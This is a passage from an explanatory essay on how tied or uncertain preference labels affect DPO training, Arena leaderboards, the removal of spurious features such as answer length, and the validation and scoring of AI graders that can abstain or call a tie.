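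They also tried correcting the shrinkage in data without ties. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its DPO counterpart in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as judge, and 53.7% with Qwen. They used ν = 5, which had worked best in trials on a much smaller model. That value implies far more ties than either AI labeller found, so it was probably a useful training setting rather than a realistic description of the labels.

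TODO, short for Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, also puts the Rao-Kupper model into DPO. Guo and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback data with different shares of ties and tested the models on MT Bench, in which GPT-4 Turbo grades answers in open-ended conversations.

| Share of ties in training data | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
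|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but ties don't seem to be the main reason. Its largest lead came on Mistral with no ties in the data. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a fixed margin, meaning the preferred response must lead by a set amount before a pair counts as settled. Also on Mistral, TODO's score fell more than DPO's as the share of ties rose. But this is not quite a fair test of keeping ties, because every training set had 20,000 pairs, so each tie replaced a clear preference. A developer with existing labels would have both.

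The better evidence for TODO comes from human votes. When 17% of the Arena training data were ties, TODO correctly predicted 78.5% of clear preferences in a test set, up from 76.8% without ties. DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. TODO's gain was 1.7 points with a tie threshold of 0.1, but only 0.3 points with a threshold of 0.5, the value used in the main experiments.

*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) makes the much bolder claim that small AI labellers that can call a tie produce better-aligned models than large AI labellers or human experts who must always pick a winner, provided training takes the ties into account. Its explanation, which resembles Rao and Kupper's, is that every labeller has a limit below which it can't detect a difference between two answers, so forced picks below that limit are noise. The paper concludes that respecting this limit matters more than using a more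 capable labeller.

The comparison changes both the labeller and the format, which makes the result harder to interpret. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes earlier work in which a weak model's forced labels sometimes matched or beat human ones, so a small model's advantage over human experts may come partly from the labeller and not only from the tie option. The comparison also doesn't show that small labellers would beat large ones if both could call a tie. If the finding holds up, it is still valuable to a developer with a limited budget, because small models are cheap and the method also works on existing datasets without new labels.

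Forced picks below the limit may also contain some signal. In the dot-image experiment, people who would have said "not sure" seem to have been right about 65% of the time when they had to guess. If preference labellers are similar, treating every "can't tell" as an exact tie discards a weak signal.

### What a draw in the Arena means

Tie-aware training treats a tie as a sign that two answers are about equally good. Chatbot leaderboards go further and treat it as evidence that the two models are about equally good. Many use Elo ratings, which come from chess, or a related system. If one model is rated 1200 and another 1000, the higher-rated model's expected score is 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A draw is below that expected score, so the higher-rated model loses points to the other (2.6 points, if the maximum change is 10).

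Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned this rule. They replayed, in order, the votes from three Arena datasets: 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search agents and 30,000 of models that accept images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Before each vote, four rating systems predicted a win, loss or draw from the current ratings. The researchers then repeated this without updating ratings after draws.

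The predictions improved, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley-Terry, and less for two more elaborate systems. The absolute gains were modest, with Elo's accuracy on the search data, for example, rising from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using fewer votes.

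Draws may reflect easy questions rather than equally good models. Almost any chatbot can name the capital of France, and two correct replies will often look alike. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often draws occurred. Draws were less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

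This is a problem for anyone who reads a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong, but much less of one for tie-aware training. DPO scores two particular answers to a particular prompt, so a training method can be right to score them equally even if the models that wrote them differ in ability. If two chatbots both reply "Paris", for example, their answers are equally good, whichever chatbot is stronger overall.

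The evidence against the tie formulas is also weaker than it first appears. Under both, draws become rarer only slowly as the gap widens. With ν = 2, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that draws would fall from 33% at zero gap to 31% at 100 Elo points (d = 0.58) and 25% at 200 points. A nearly flat pattern therefore fits the formula if few comparisons in the Arena had gaps much above 100 points, but if many were nearer 200 points, the formula fails for whole models.

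Part of the gain from ignoring draws could come from how rating systems count them. Counting a draw as half a win and half a loss has the same average effect as a coin flip, which makes rating gaps look too small. Under Davidson's model, the decisive votes alone give the right gap. Ignoring draws would then be better than counting them as halves, and a formula that explicitly accounts for ties could be better still.

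*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) builds such a formula for Arena votes, in which both the models' scores and the Rao-Kupper tie parameter depend on the prompt. A tie can then be likely on an easy question even if the two models are not equally capable in general.

Arena has given voters two draw buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", which many analyses merge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked them separately across 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, so voters had become harder to please but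 hadn't changed their minds about which model was better.

Merging the two buttons makes this change in standards look like a change in the models' relative strength. Suppose the stronger model always wins 60% of decisive votes and ties stay at 19%. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% and counts as a draw, the apparent difference between the models falls from about 46 Elo points to 40.

The distinction also matters in training, because a tie between two good answers is a reason to leave both alone, while a tie between two bad ones suggests that the model should write something else. The tie term in the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so it treats both cases the same. *When Labelers Stay Silent* sorts its ties into "both good" and "both bad" for this reason, and *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* makes "both bad" more likely when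 both models have low scores.

People can apply the distinction fairly consistently. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths and could choose A, B, both equally good or both equally bad. All three chose the same option on 70 pairs and split three ways on only five. Other forms combine options that mean different things. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a separate "tie" button but puts "both bad" and "cannot judge" together, so two wrong answers and an unclear question get the same label.

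A tie can also come from a judge who missed a real difference. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies AI judges, calls this "resolution loss" and distinguishes it from justified ties. In one set of 100 question-and-answer pairs, two people independently both judged the plainer answer better in 91. An AI judge that calls those pairs ties has missed a difference that people can see, and training on its verdicts would teach a model to ignore that difference.

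## Training on ties to weaken irrelevant features

Developers can also use ties to teach a model what to ignore. One of the two equally good answers about Ninette de Valois ended with the line "Confidence: 95%". If a developer trains a model to score the two equally, the model should learn not to give an answer extra credit for such a line.

A spurious feature correlates with quality in the training data but does not make an answer good. Length is the usual example, because good answers are often long. Politeness, formatting and agreement with the user can also be spurious.

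### What preference training learns besides quality

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much weight DPO gives to such features. It treats the model's score for an answer as a weighted sum of causal features, which make the answer good, and spurious ones, which don't. It proves that a spurious feature almost always gets some weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it correlates with quality. More data of the same kind doesn't remove that weight. The proof assumes that score gaps between answers stay small enough during training that the curve converting them into probabilities is nearly straight.

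With one causal feature (quality) and one spurious feature (length), both on the same scale, their formula reduces to

weight on length = (2/β) × (l − ρq) / (1 − ρ²).

Here q and l are the winners' average leads in quality and length, ρ measures how strongly the two leads are correlated, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If q = 0.4, l = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, length gets 40% as much weight as quality.

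The weight is zero when l = ρq, meaning that winners are longer only to the extent that their quality would predict. This happens under ideal conditions, although the theorem excludes it as a coincidence. Suppose labellers judge only quality, with the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the model being trained can measure quality exactly. DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data the model learns the labellers' choice probabilities, which don't depend on length. In one of the paper's simulations, which used labellers like these, the spurious weights rose at first and then gradually fell during training.

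*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* is too sweeping when it says that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with value, even if every label is correct. But real models measure quality imperfectly, so a correlated feature such as length helps them predict which answer will win, and training rewards them for using it.

Giving weight to length does no harm while longer answers remain better, but it causes problems when that correlation changes after deployment. In one of the paper's examples, safe answers in the training data contain a lot of hedging, and the model later rates unsafe answers as safe because they contain even more.

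### Balancing the labels

The proposed remedy, tie training, leaves the loss function unchanged. The developer collects pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways, picks the "winner" of each pair with a coin flip, and mixes these pairs with the ordinary ones. Including each pair twice, with each answer winning once, also works.

Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, and let σ(m) be the Bradley-Terry probability that the first one wins. With both labels, the average loss on the pair is

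−½[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)] = ½ ln(2 + e^m + e^(−m)).

The loss averaged over the two opposite labels is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap m between the answers' scores is 0. At a gap of 2, the average loss is 1.13 and the model gives the first answer an 88% chance. The label that agrees with the model widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, while the label that disagrees narrows it with a strength of 0.88, so together they shrink the gap.

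Features that the two answers share cancel out of the gap, so a tied pair directly changes only the weights of features that differ. If the answers differ only in the confidence line, only the weight on that line changes. Pairs that differ in many ways can weaken many weights at once, so a developer doesn't need to know which features are spurious.

The pressure also stops when the gap reaches zero. This is an advantage over training on pairs in which the better answer lacks the spurious feature, since too many of those pairs could make a model avoid the feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses a method between these two. It labels every tie against the usual direction of the bias and weights these pairs so that the average difference in style cancels out. Unlike labeling ties by coin flip, this requires knowing the direction of the bias.

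Moya and colleagues also give a formula for how far the spurious weights fall. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and let k be how much the spurious features vary within tied pairs compared with ordinary ones. In the simplest case, the remaining fraction of the spurious weight is at most

α / (α + (1 − α)k).

With 30% ties, at most 32% of the weight remains when k = 5, but up to 70% can remain when k = 1, so ties help much more when the two answers look very different. The result also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the pull towards spurious features by changing how the features interact.

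The weights on quality can still change indirectly, because once the spurious weights shrink, the model has to rely more on the quality weights to fit ordinary pairs. In a simulation, this moved the quality weights most of the way to the values they would have had if the model had been trained on only the causal features.

A loss built for forced choices can therefore represent "no difference", as long as the labels are balanced. The Rao-Kupper version of DPO has a separate term for ties, but with its threshold set to zero, that term changes the gap exactly as the two opposite labels do together. If labellers who saw no difference flipped fair coins, their forced picks would already amount to training on ties. A tie option lets the developer randomize the label instead, so that a labeller's preference for long answers doesn't decide the result.

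Asking labellers to look harder and pick the slightly better answer would be a poor substitute for training on ties. It takes more work, and an irrelevant feature is most likely to sway labellers' judgement when the answers are close in quality.

### Tests on a small network and on hotels

The first test beyond simple weighted sums used a small neural network. Moya and colleagues generated items that each had a hidden quality score, causal features and spurious features, and scrambled the features together so that the network's inputs did not distinguish the two kinds. They then tested the network on pairs in which the spurious correlations were reversed.

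When trained only on ordinary pairs, the network chose correctly about 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs, though adding ties helped only a little when the training set was small.

In training, one spurious feature seems to have tracked quality much more closely than the ten causal features combined, so relying on it was the best way to predict the labels. The tied pairs also differed in the same features that the test reversed.

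The second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Spurious details such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees had a 0.99 correlation with quality in the training data. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the combined dataset. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best spurious details and the other had the worst. In less informative ties, the spurious details still followed the small differences in quality between the hotels.

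| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The informative ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the correlation was reversed and did not lower it when the correlation stayed the same. The gain with the correlation removed may be slightly overstated. The paper's figure for ordinary training in that test is 74.0% overall, but 74.5% when the first hotel was better and 77.8% when the second was, and the overall figure can't be lower than both.

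A model that ignored the spurious details completely should do about equally well in all three tests, so this model probably still relied on them somewhat. It is also unclear why it did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed.

Even a small share of ties helped. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.1% to about 75.5%, and making them 50% raised it to 86.4%.

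The models trained with ties also had more training data. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain the gain, because extra ordinary pairs didn't help the small network and because informative ties beat the same number of less informative ones. The second argument is stronger because it comes from the same model and task. But it applies only to the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie, and the researchers did not test Llama with extra ordinary pairs.

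### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are more useful than others, and a few do harm. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of individual ties in a simple model and found that some increased the model's overall reliance on spurious features. For example, if long answers also tend to use more bold text, a tie that lowers the weight on length may lead ordinary training to raise the weight on bold text.

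Their least resource-intensive way of choosing ties is to train a model on ordinary pairs, then pick the ties where its scores for the two options differ most. If the model already scores both options equally, there is no error to correct. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random.

Another experiment used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with emojis inserted so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. Training with 500 selected ties gave 68.4% on the test, and 500 random ties gave 59.3%. Both figures are much lower than on the hotel task, even though the number of emojis was the only spurious feature planted, and the ties removed exactly that.

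### What if the ties are wrong?

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled quality or knew which features to change, so they could build ties reliably. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. The post suggests giving human or AI labellers a tie option, or asking a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality and having labellers check the result.

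Small random mistakes by the judge should do little damage. Moya and colleagues simulated ties that differed slightly in quality, and the spurious weights still fell sharply. Larger mistakes would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality.

Biased mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose a judge is impressed by length and calls a long answer and a better short one equal. A model that scores better answers higher can score these two equally only if it also gives credit for length, so training on the tie teaches it the judge's bias. The simulation didn't test this, because its errors in quality were unrelated to the spurious features.

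Tie training can still help if the judge is more careful when identifying ties than when labelling ordinary pairs. An expert who checks the facts in both answers could identify ties that weaken a model's tendency to favor answers that merely sound convincing. But the ties can't correct errors that the expert also misses.

Choosing ties by the size of the score gap may favor pairs that were wrongly labeled as ties. If a model gives very different scores to two answers that a judge called equal, the model may be relying on a spurious feature, or the judge may have missed a real difference. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties, and its experiments don't show how often a missed difference would explain the gap for real answers.

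### Why ties hurt ordinary DPO elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with the translation and summarisation experiments in the previous section, where Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened performance. One difference is that they chose the winners of tied pairs by BLEURT score in translation and by the dataset's existing preference in summarisation, and neither method balances the labels. If BLEURT scores a certain style slightly higher, for example, the model would learn that style from the tied pairs.

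This probably isn't the whole explanation. During training on the translation data, the model's score gaps on tied pairs hardly grew, which suggests the winners of those pairs were nearly as unpredictable as coin flips. Adding ties made the model less decisive about clear pairs. On new translations, the average score gap between a clearly better version and a clearly worse one fell from 8.2 to 2.4. Ties also made up half of the translation data, compared with 30% in the main hotel experiment.

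The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Chen and colleagues graded text that their models wrote, on the same kind of task as in training. Moya and colleagues measured how often a model chose the better hotel, and ties helped only when the spurious correlations changed. Both findings can be true if ties make a model more robust to such changes but also make it learn less from clear preferences. Ties did not make the hotel model worse on familiar data, but choosing between two hotels is much simpler than writing a good translation. Repeating the translation experiment with coin-flip labels, and testing the models on both familiar and shifted data, would show whether balanced ties avoid the loss in quality.

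## Grading AI outputs when more than one rating is reasonable

Developers now leave much of the work of rating outputs to AI models, including deciding whether two answers are equally good. Before relying on an AI grader, a developer compares its ratings with people's, usually assuming that every output has one correct rating.

### How developers check an AI grader

Several people rate each output in a test set, and the developer takes the majority answer as the "gold" label. The grader earns a point whenever its rating matches. Matches can be cheap, though. If only 10 of 100 comments are toxic, a grader that calls everything harmless agrees with people on 90 of them. Many developers therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

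κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if they kept their usual mix of ratings but handed them out at random. The grader that calls everything harmless has a kappa of zero.

A gold label makes sense for checking whether an answer names the right capital city, but less sense for judging whether a comment such as "You people never learn" is toxic. The rater may not know who "you people" are, and the guidelines may not specify whether contempt without an insult counts. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of their work on response sets, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that such items have no single correct rating, so hiring better raters won't produce a gold label that means much.

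### From reasonable answers to forced picks

To work out what forced choice does to these items, Guerdan and colleagues separate what raters think from what they click. Let θ list the share of raters who hold each response set, and let O list the share who pick each answer when they may pick only one. A matrix F connects the two. Each of its columns gives the chance that a rater with a particular response set picks each answer. Then

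O = Fθ.

Suppose humans and an AI grader hold exactly the same views about a comment, but resolve "both are reasonable" in opposite directions. (An AI grader also has a distribution of answers, because a researcher can ask it the same question many times.)

| Response set | Share of raters | Humans who pick "toxic" | AI replies that pick "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" | 30% | 100% | 100% |
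| Only "not toxic" | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The share that picks "toxic" is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 38% for the humans and 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 62% for the AI. The gold label is therefore "not toxic" and the AI's usual answer is "toxic", so the developer marks the AI wrong even though its underlying judgements are identical to the humans'.

A grader can also match the human picks perfectly and still get the decision wrong. Suppose another grader never finds both answers reasonable and picks "toxic" 38% of the time, just as the humans do. Among the humans, 70% find "toxic" at least reasonable, but this grader does so in only 38% of its replies. If a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it should hide this one. This grader's ratings would leave the comment up, while the first grader's would correctly hide it.

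Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced picks reveal raters' response sets only if the form has an option for every possible set. Even a developer who knew that humans resolve "both" to "not toxic" four times in five could not work out the sets from the picks, because 25% for "toxic" only, 10% for "not toxic" only and 65% for both would also produce 38% "toxic" picks. A clearly defined "Maybe" option is enough for a yes-or-no question, but a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so raters would have to tick every score they find reasonable.

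Asking a small sample of raters in both formats can also partly repair old data. In the example, about 52% of the humans who pick "not toxic" also find "toxic" reasonable. Adding them to those who pick "toxic" gives 38% + 0.52 × 62%, or about 70%. For the AI, the corresponding share is 21%, and 62% + 0.21 × 38% is also about 70%.

The AI grader's habit of calling unclear comments toxic does seem to be a real difference if it will also give forced picks in use. Guerdan and colleagues respond that whoever runs the filter should decide what happens to unclear comments, since a children's site and a research archive may want different rules. That requires the grader itself to report its response sets, so changing only the form that human raters fill in would not be enough.

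### How much the choice of grader changes

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks. For each task, they chose the best grader by various agreement measures, then measured how well it decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how many outputs had some property. They report that graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets.

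An earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, shows how this happens on a toxicity task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the best forced-choice agreement with people, and Mistral Small came seventh. When the models were measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The models also resolved doubt very differently. When they picked the negative answer about a summary's fluency, the estimated chance that they also found the positive answer reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%.

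These results have a serious gap because nobody asked the human raters for response sets. The datasets contained only forced picks, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a rate at which people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They built human response sets from that rate, then repeated the analysis for different rates within the range they had measured in the models. A developer could therefore suffer the loss of up to 31% if people would accept a second answer they didn't pick about as often as AI models do, which remains an open question. The researchers also scored the filtering and estimation tasks by response sets, which favors measures based on response sets.

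But some of the loss does not depend on guesses about people. In the earlier version, graders could be ranked wrongly even if the humans had no hidden second answers, because the models had them. On the fluency task, choosing a grader by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

Forced choice did better when the developer kept the full split of human picks instead of only the majority label. The most reliable measure based on that split was KL divergence from the human split to the grader's, which heavily penalises a grader for almost never giving an answer that many people gave. Developers who used it selected graders nearly as well as with response sets, until the assumed rate of hidden second answers reached 20% to 30%. This supports the defence of forced choice as long as few raters have a second answer that the format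 hides.

Guerdan and colleagues base their recommendations on how much the developer can still change. Someone designing a new form should add a clearly defined "Maybe" or "Tie", or collect response sets if the question has too many options for that. Someone who already has a large set of forced picks should collect ratings in both formats for a small part of it. In the experiments, 100 such paired ratings did almost as well as response sets for everything. If there is no money for new ratings, the developer should at least compare full splits. Response sets may take raters more effort, but the experiments didn't measure how much.

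*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of correction, which keeps the single gold label. Its example is a grader that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect responses and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. If half the responses are correct, the grader will pass 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of them, and a developer who knows both error rates can work back to 50%. This is sensible when each response is either correct or incorrect. If the correction were applied to many comments like the toxic one above, it would treat the AI's 62% as an error and pull it towards 38%, which only reproduces the way people happened to break ties.

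### Scoring a grader that may abstain

When graders can answer "Maybe" or "cannot assess", researchers have to decide how to count those answers. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 papers on AI graders and found that researchers sometimes drop ties and abstentions, sometimes merge them with another answer, and almost never present this as a deliberate choice.

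The choice changes the result. Rao and Callison-Burch made up an example in which a human and an AI each decide whether 100 outputs meet a criterion:

| Human rating | AI: met | AI: not met | AI: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The same 100 pairs of ratings support three different reports of how good the grader is.

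| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Outputs counted | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop any output on which either rater abstained | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a separate answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Dropping abstentions measures how well the two agree when both commit to an answer, but it also rewards a grader for avoiding hard cases. A grader that is right on 80 of 100 outputs could abstain on 20 where it is right only half the time, and its accuracy would rise from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80). A developer may want this if people will handle the other 20, but readers need to know that the grader abstained on them. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of outputs on which the grader committed to an answer, next to its accuracy.

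In the example, counting abstentions as "not met" turns ten disagreements into agreements, because one rater said "not met" and the other said "cannot assess". It also discards the information that the "cannot assess" option was meant to collect. Keeping a separate category avoids this but requires deciding whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" is as bad as confusing "met" with "not met". Even when both raters abstain, they may disagree about why. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, AI graders typically abstain because the output lacks evidence, and people because the criterion is ambiguous.

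On yes-or-no ratings, five popular measures of correlation all give the same number, so a paper that reports several of them seems to have more support than it does. Adding a third option makes this bad habit harder, because the measures then usually give different numbers.

Differences in how often graders call ties can also distort comparisons between them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how AI graders compare chatbot answers containing adverts, publishes each grader's tie rate for this reason. Two graders with the same taste will disagree often if one calls a tie whenever the answers are close and the other rarely does. Kappa doesn't remove the problem, because different tie rates affect it too.

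### When people want different things

Much of the disagreement about chatbot answers is between people who each have a clear preference, and a tie option does little to reduce it. *Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets of paired answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers, but left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Even so, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

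They then read samples of the split pairs and recorded why people seemed to disagree. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
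| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the split pairs, so the usual practice of taking the majority label and treating the rest as noise discards mostly real preferences. The categories are a judgement call, and the three researchers who applied them agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

To find out what a reward model learns from such data, the researchers trained two Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B. One used majority labels and the other every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 means it scored both answers equally.

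| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on the winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most people called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| People were split | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| People were split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

With majority labels, the model was as confident about split pairs as about pairs on which people agreed. Keeping every label didn't fix this, contrary to the defence of forced choice, because it lowered the model's confidence on all pairs. That confidence may have been about right on average, but it still didn't distinguish the divisive pairs from the others.

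This may have more to do with the models than with the labels. Both models predicted individual annotators' choices only about 65% of the time, so they had learned little about what people prefer, let alone when people disagree. A larger model trained on more data might do better with the same kind of labels.

The researchers got better results with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, described by an average and a spread, instead of a single score. It learns from all the labels on the form, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. They measured how often each model ranked a strongly split pair as more divisive than one on which people agreed, where guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the new one scored 0.62, with the same accuracy at predicting preferences. An older method that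 also predicts a spread, but doesn't use ties or the strength of preferences, scored 0.55 and was much less accurate at predicting preferences. That suggests the richer labels helped, although the two methods differ in other ways. A score of 0.62 is still too low to identify divisive pairs reliably.

AI graders had a similar problem with split pairs, even though they could call a tie. On MultiPref, a grader named a winner for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of the pairs on which they split. It named a winner for only 43% of the pairs that most people called a tie, so it did use the tie option. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when people split (57%) than when they agreed (65%). *Diverging Preferences* argues that an ideal grader would call split pairs ties. This would avoid rewarding one side, but it would misrepresent the annotators, who did not find the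 answers equal. A grader that predicted how people would split would be more informative.

This hurts models that follow a consistent policy for difficult requests. When people split over whether a chatbot should have refused, the grader preferred the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. The researchers also used a model that predicts a spread of ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. Twenty-one of them involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's grader preferred compliance every time. In six cases a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the clarifying response lost in five of them. A developer who trains on such verdicts will get a model that asks fewer questions, whether or not users want that.

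### When graders leave the option unused

AI graders may also fail to report uncertainty even when explicitly instructed to. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on AVeriTeC, a dataset of factual claims with evidence attached. A grader could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. The instructions described "conflicting" in detail, prohibited reducing such cases to one side, and gave three examples.

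A panel of three AI graders picked a side on 18.7% of 150 claims labeled as conflicting in the dataset, and four individual graders did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but was qualified for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

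The graders often seem to have detected the conflict. When Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was mixed, two of them reported mixed evidence for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, but for under 12% of those where picking a side was correct. A separate question about conflict could therefore catch many of these errors. But asking graders to break down their own reasoning led them to label one-sided evidence as conflicting.

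These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu did not complete a planned check of them. "Refutes" is not an absurd answer to the claim about masks, which does not mention lung disease. For some of the apparent errors, two labels may have been reasonable and the dataset recorded only one. Even the worst of the four graders gave a neutral answer on about half of the conflicting claims.

Some human wargames let participants vote "not sure" and treat the number of such votes as a sign of how divisive a result is. In *Thumb on the scale* (October 2026), Epstein gave the same option to a panel of four AI models from different developers, and none of them used it. A stated confidence below 0.4 counted as an abstention. The panel ruled on 378 actions from nine games in which players propose actions, an umpire sets how hard each one is, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides whether it succeeds.

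None of the 1,511 individual rulings fell below that threshold. The lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. The graders did have reason for doubt. When Epstein ran two of the models again under the same rules, working alone, they changed the outcome of 13.5% and 15.9% of actions with the die rolls held fixed. (The second runs came six weeks later, so updates to the models may explain part of this.)

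The cutoff may be as responsible as the graders for how few rulings were withheld. A threshold of 0.4 makes sense only if a wrong ruling loses fewer points than a right one gains. The average confidence was 0.76, which is well short of certainty and barely above the 0.75 threshold that goes with a 3-point penalty, so a higher cutoff might have produced many abstentions. Without correct answers to compare with, the experiment can't show whether those would have been the right rulings to withhold.

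Disagreement within a panel is another possible warning sign, and it can be measured without a "not sure" option. Epstein expected the panel's ruling to lead to a different outcome from the game's rulebook more often when the gap between the most and least generous graders was wider. But the correlation was 0.02, and outcomes differed on 9.1% of actions when the graders were close together and 10.5% when they were far apart.

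This is weaker evidence against using the spread than it looks. Epstein compared the panel with the rulebook and did not run the panel twice, so the test doesn't show whether divided panels are more likely to change their own rulings. Also, a difference in the required roll usually doesn't change the outcome. If the rulebook requires a 9 and the panel a 12, the outcome differs only on a roll of 9, 10 or 11, which happens 15% of the time. Only 40 outcomes changed in total.

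A panel of AI models can also agree on marks that human examiners dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 AI models marked answers from the Thai bar exam. They broadly agreed on the uncontested answers. On the contested ones, one examiner disagreed with the other two, while 22 of the 26 models sided with the pair and only one came close to the lone examiner. Three examiners are too few to show that the models are more uniform than examiners in general, since a group of three would still contain a dissenter about 39% of the time if 85% of all examiners shared the majority view. But a developer who consulted only the models would have seen little sign that the marking was disputed.

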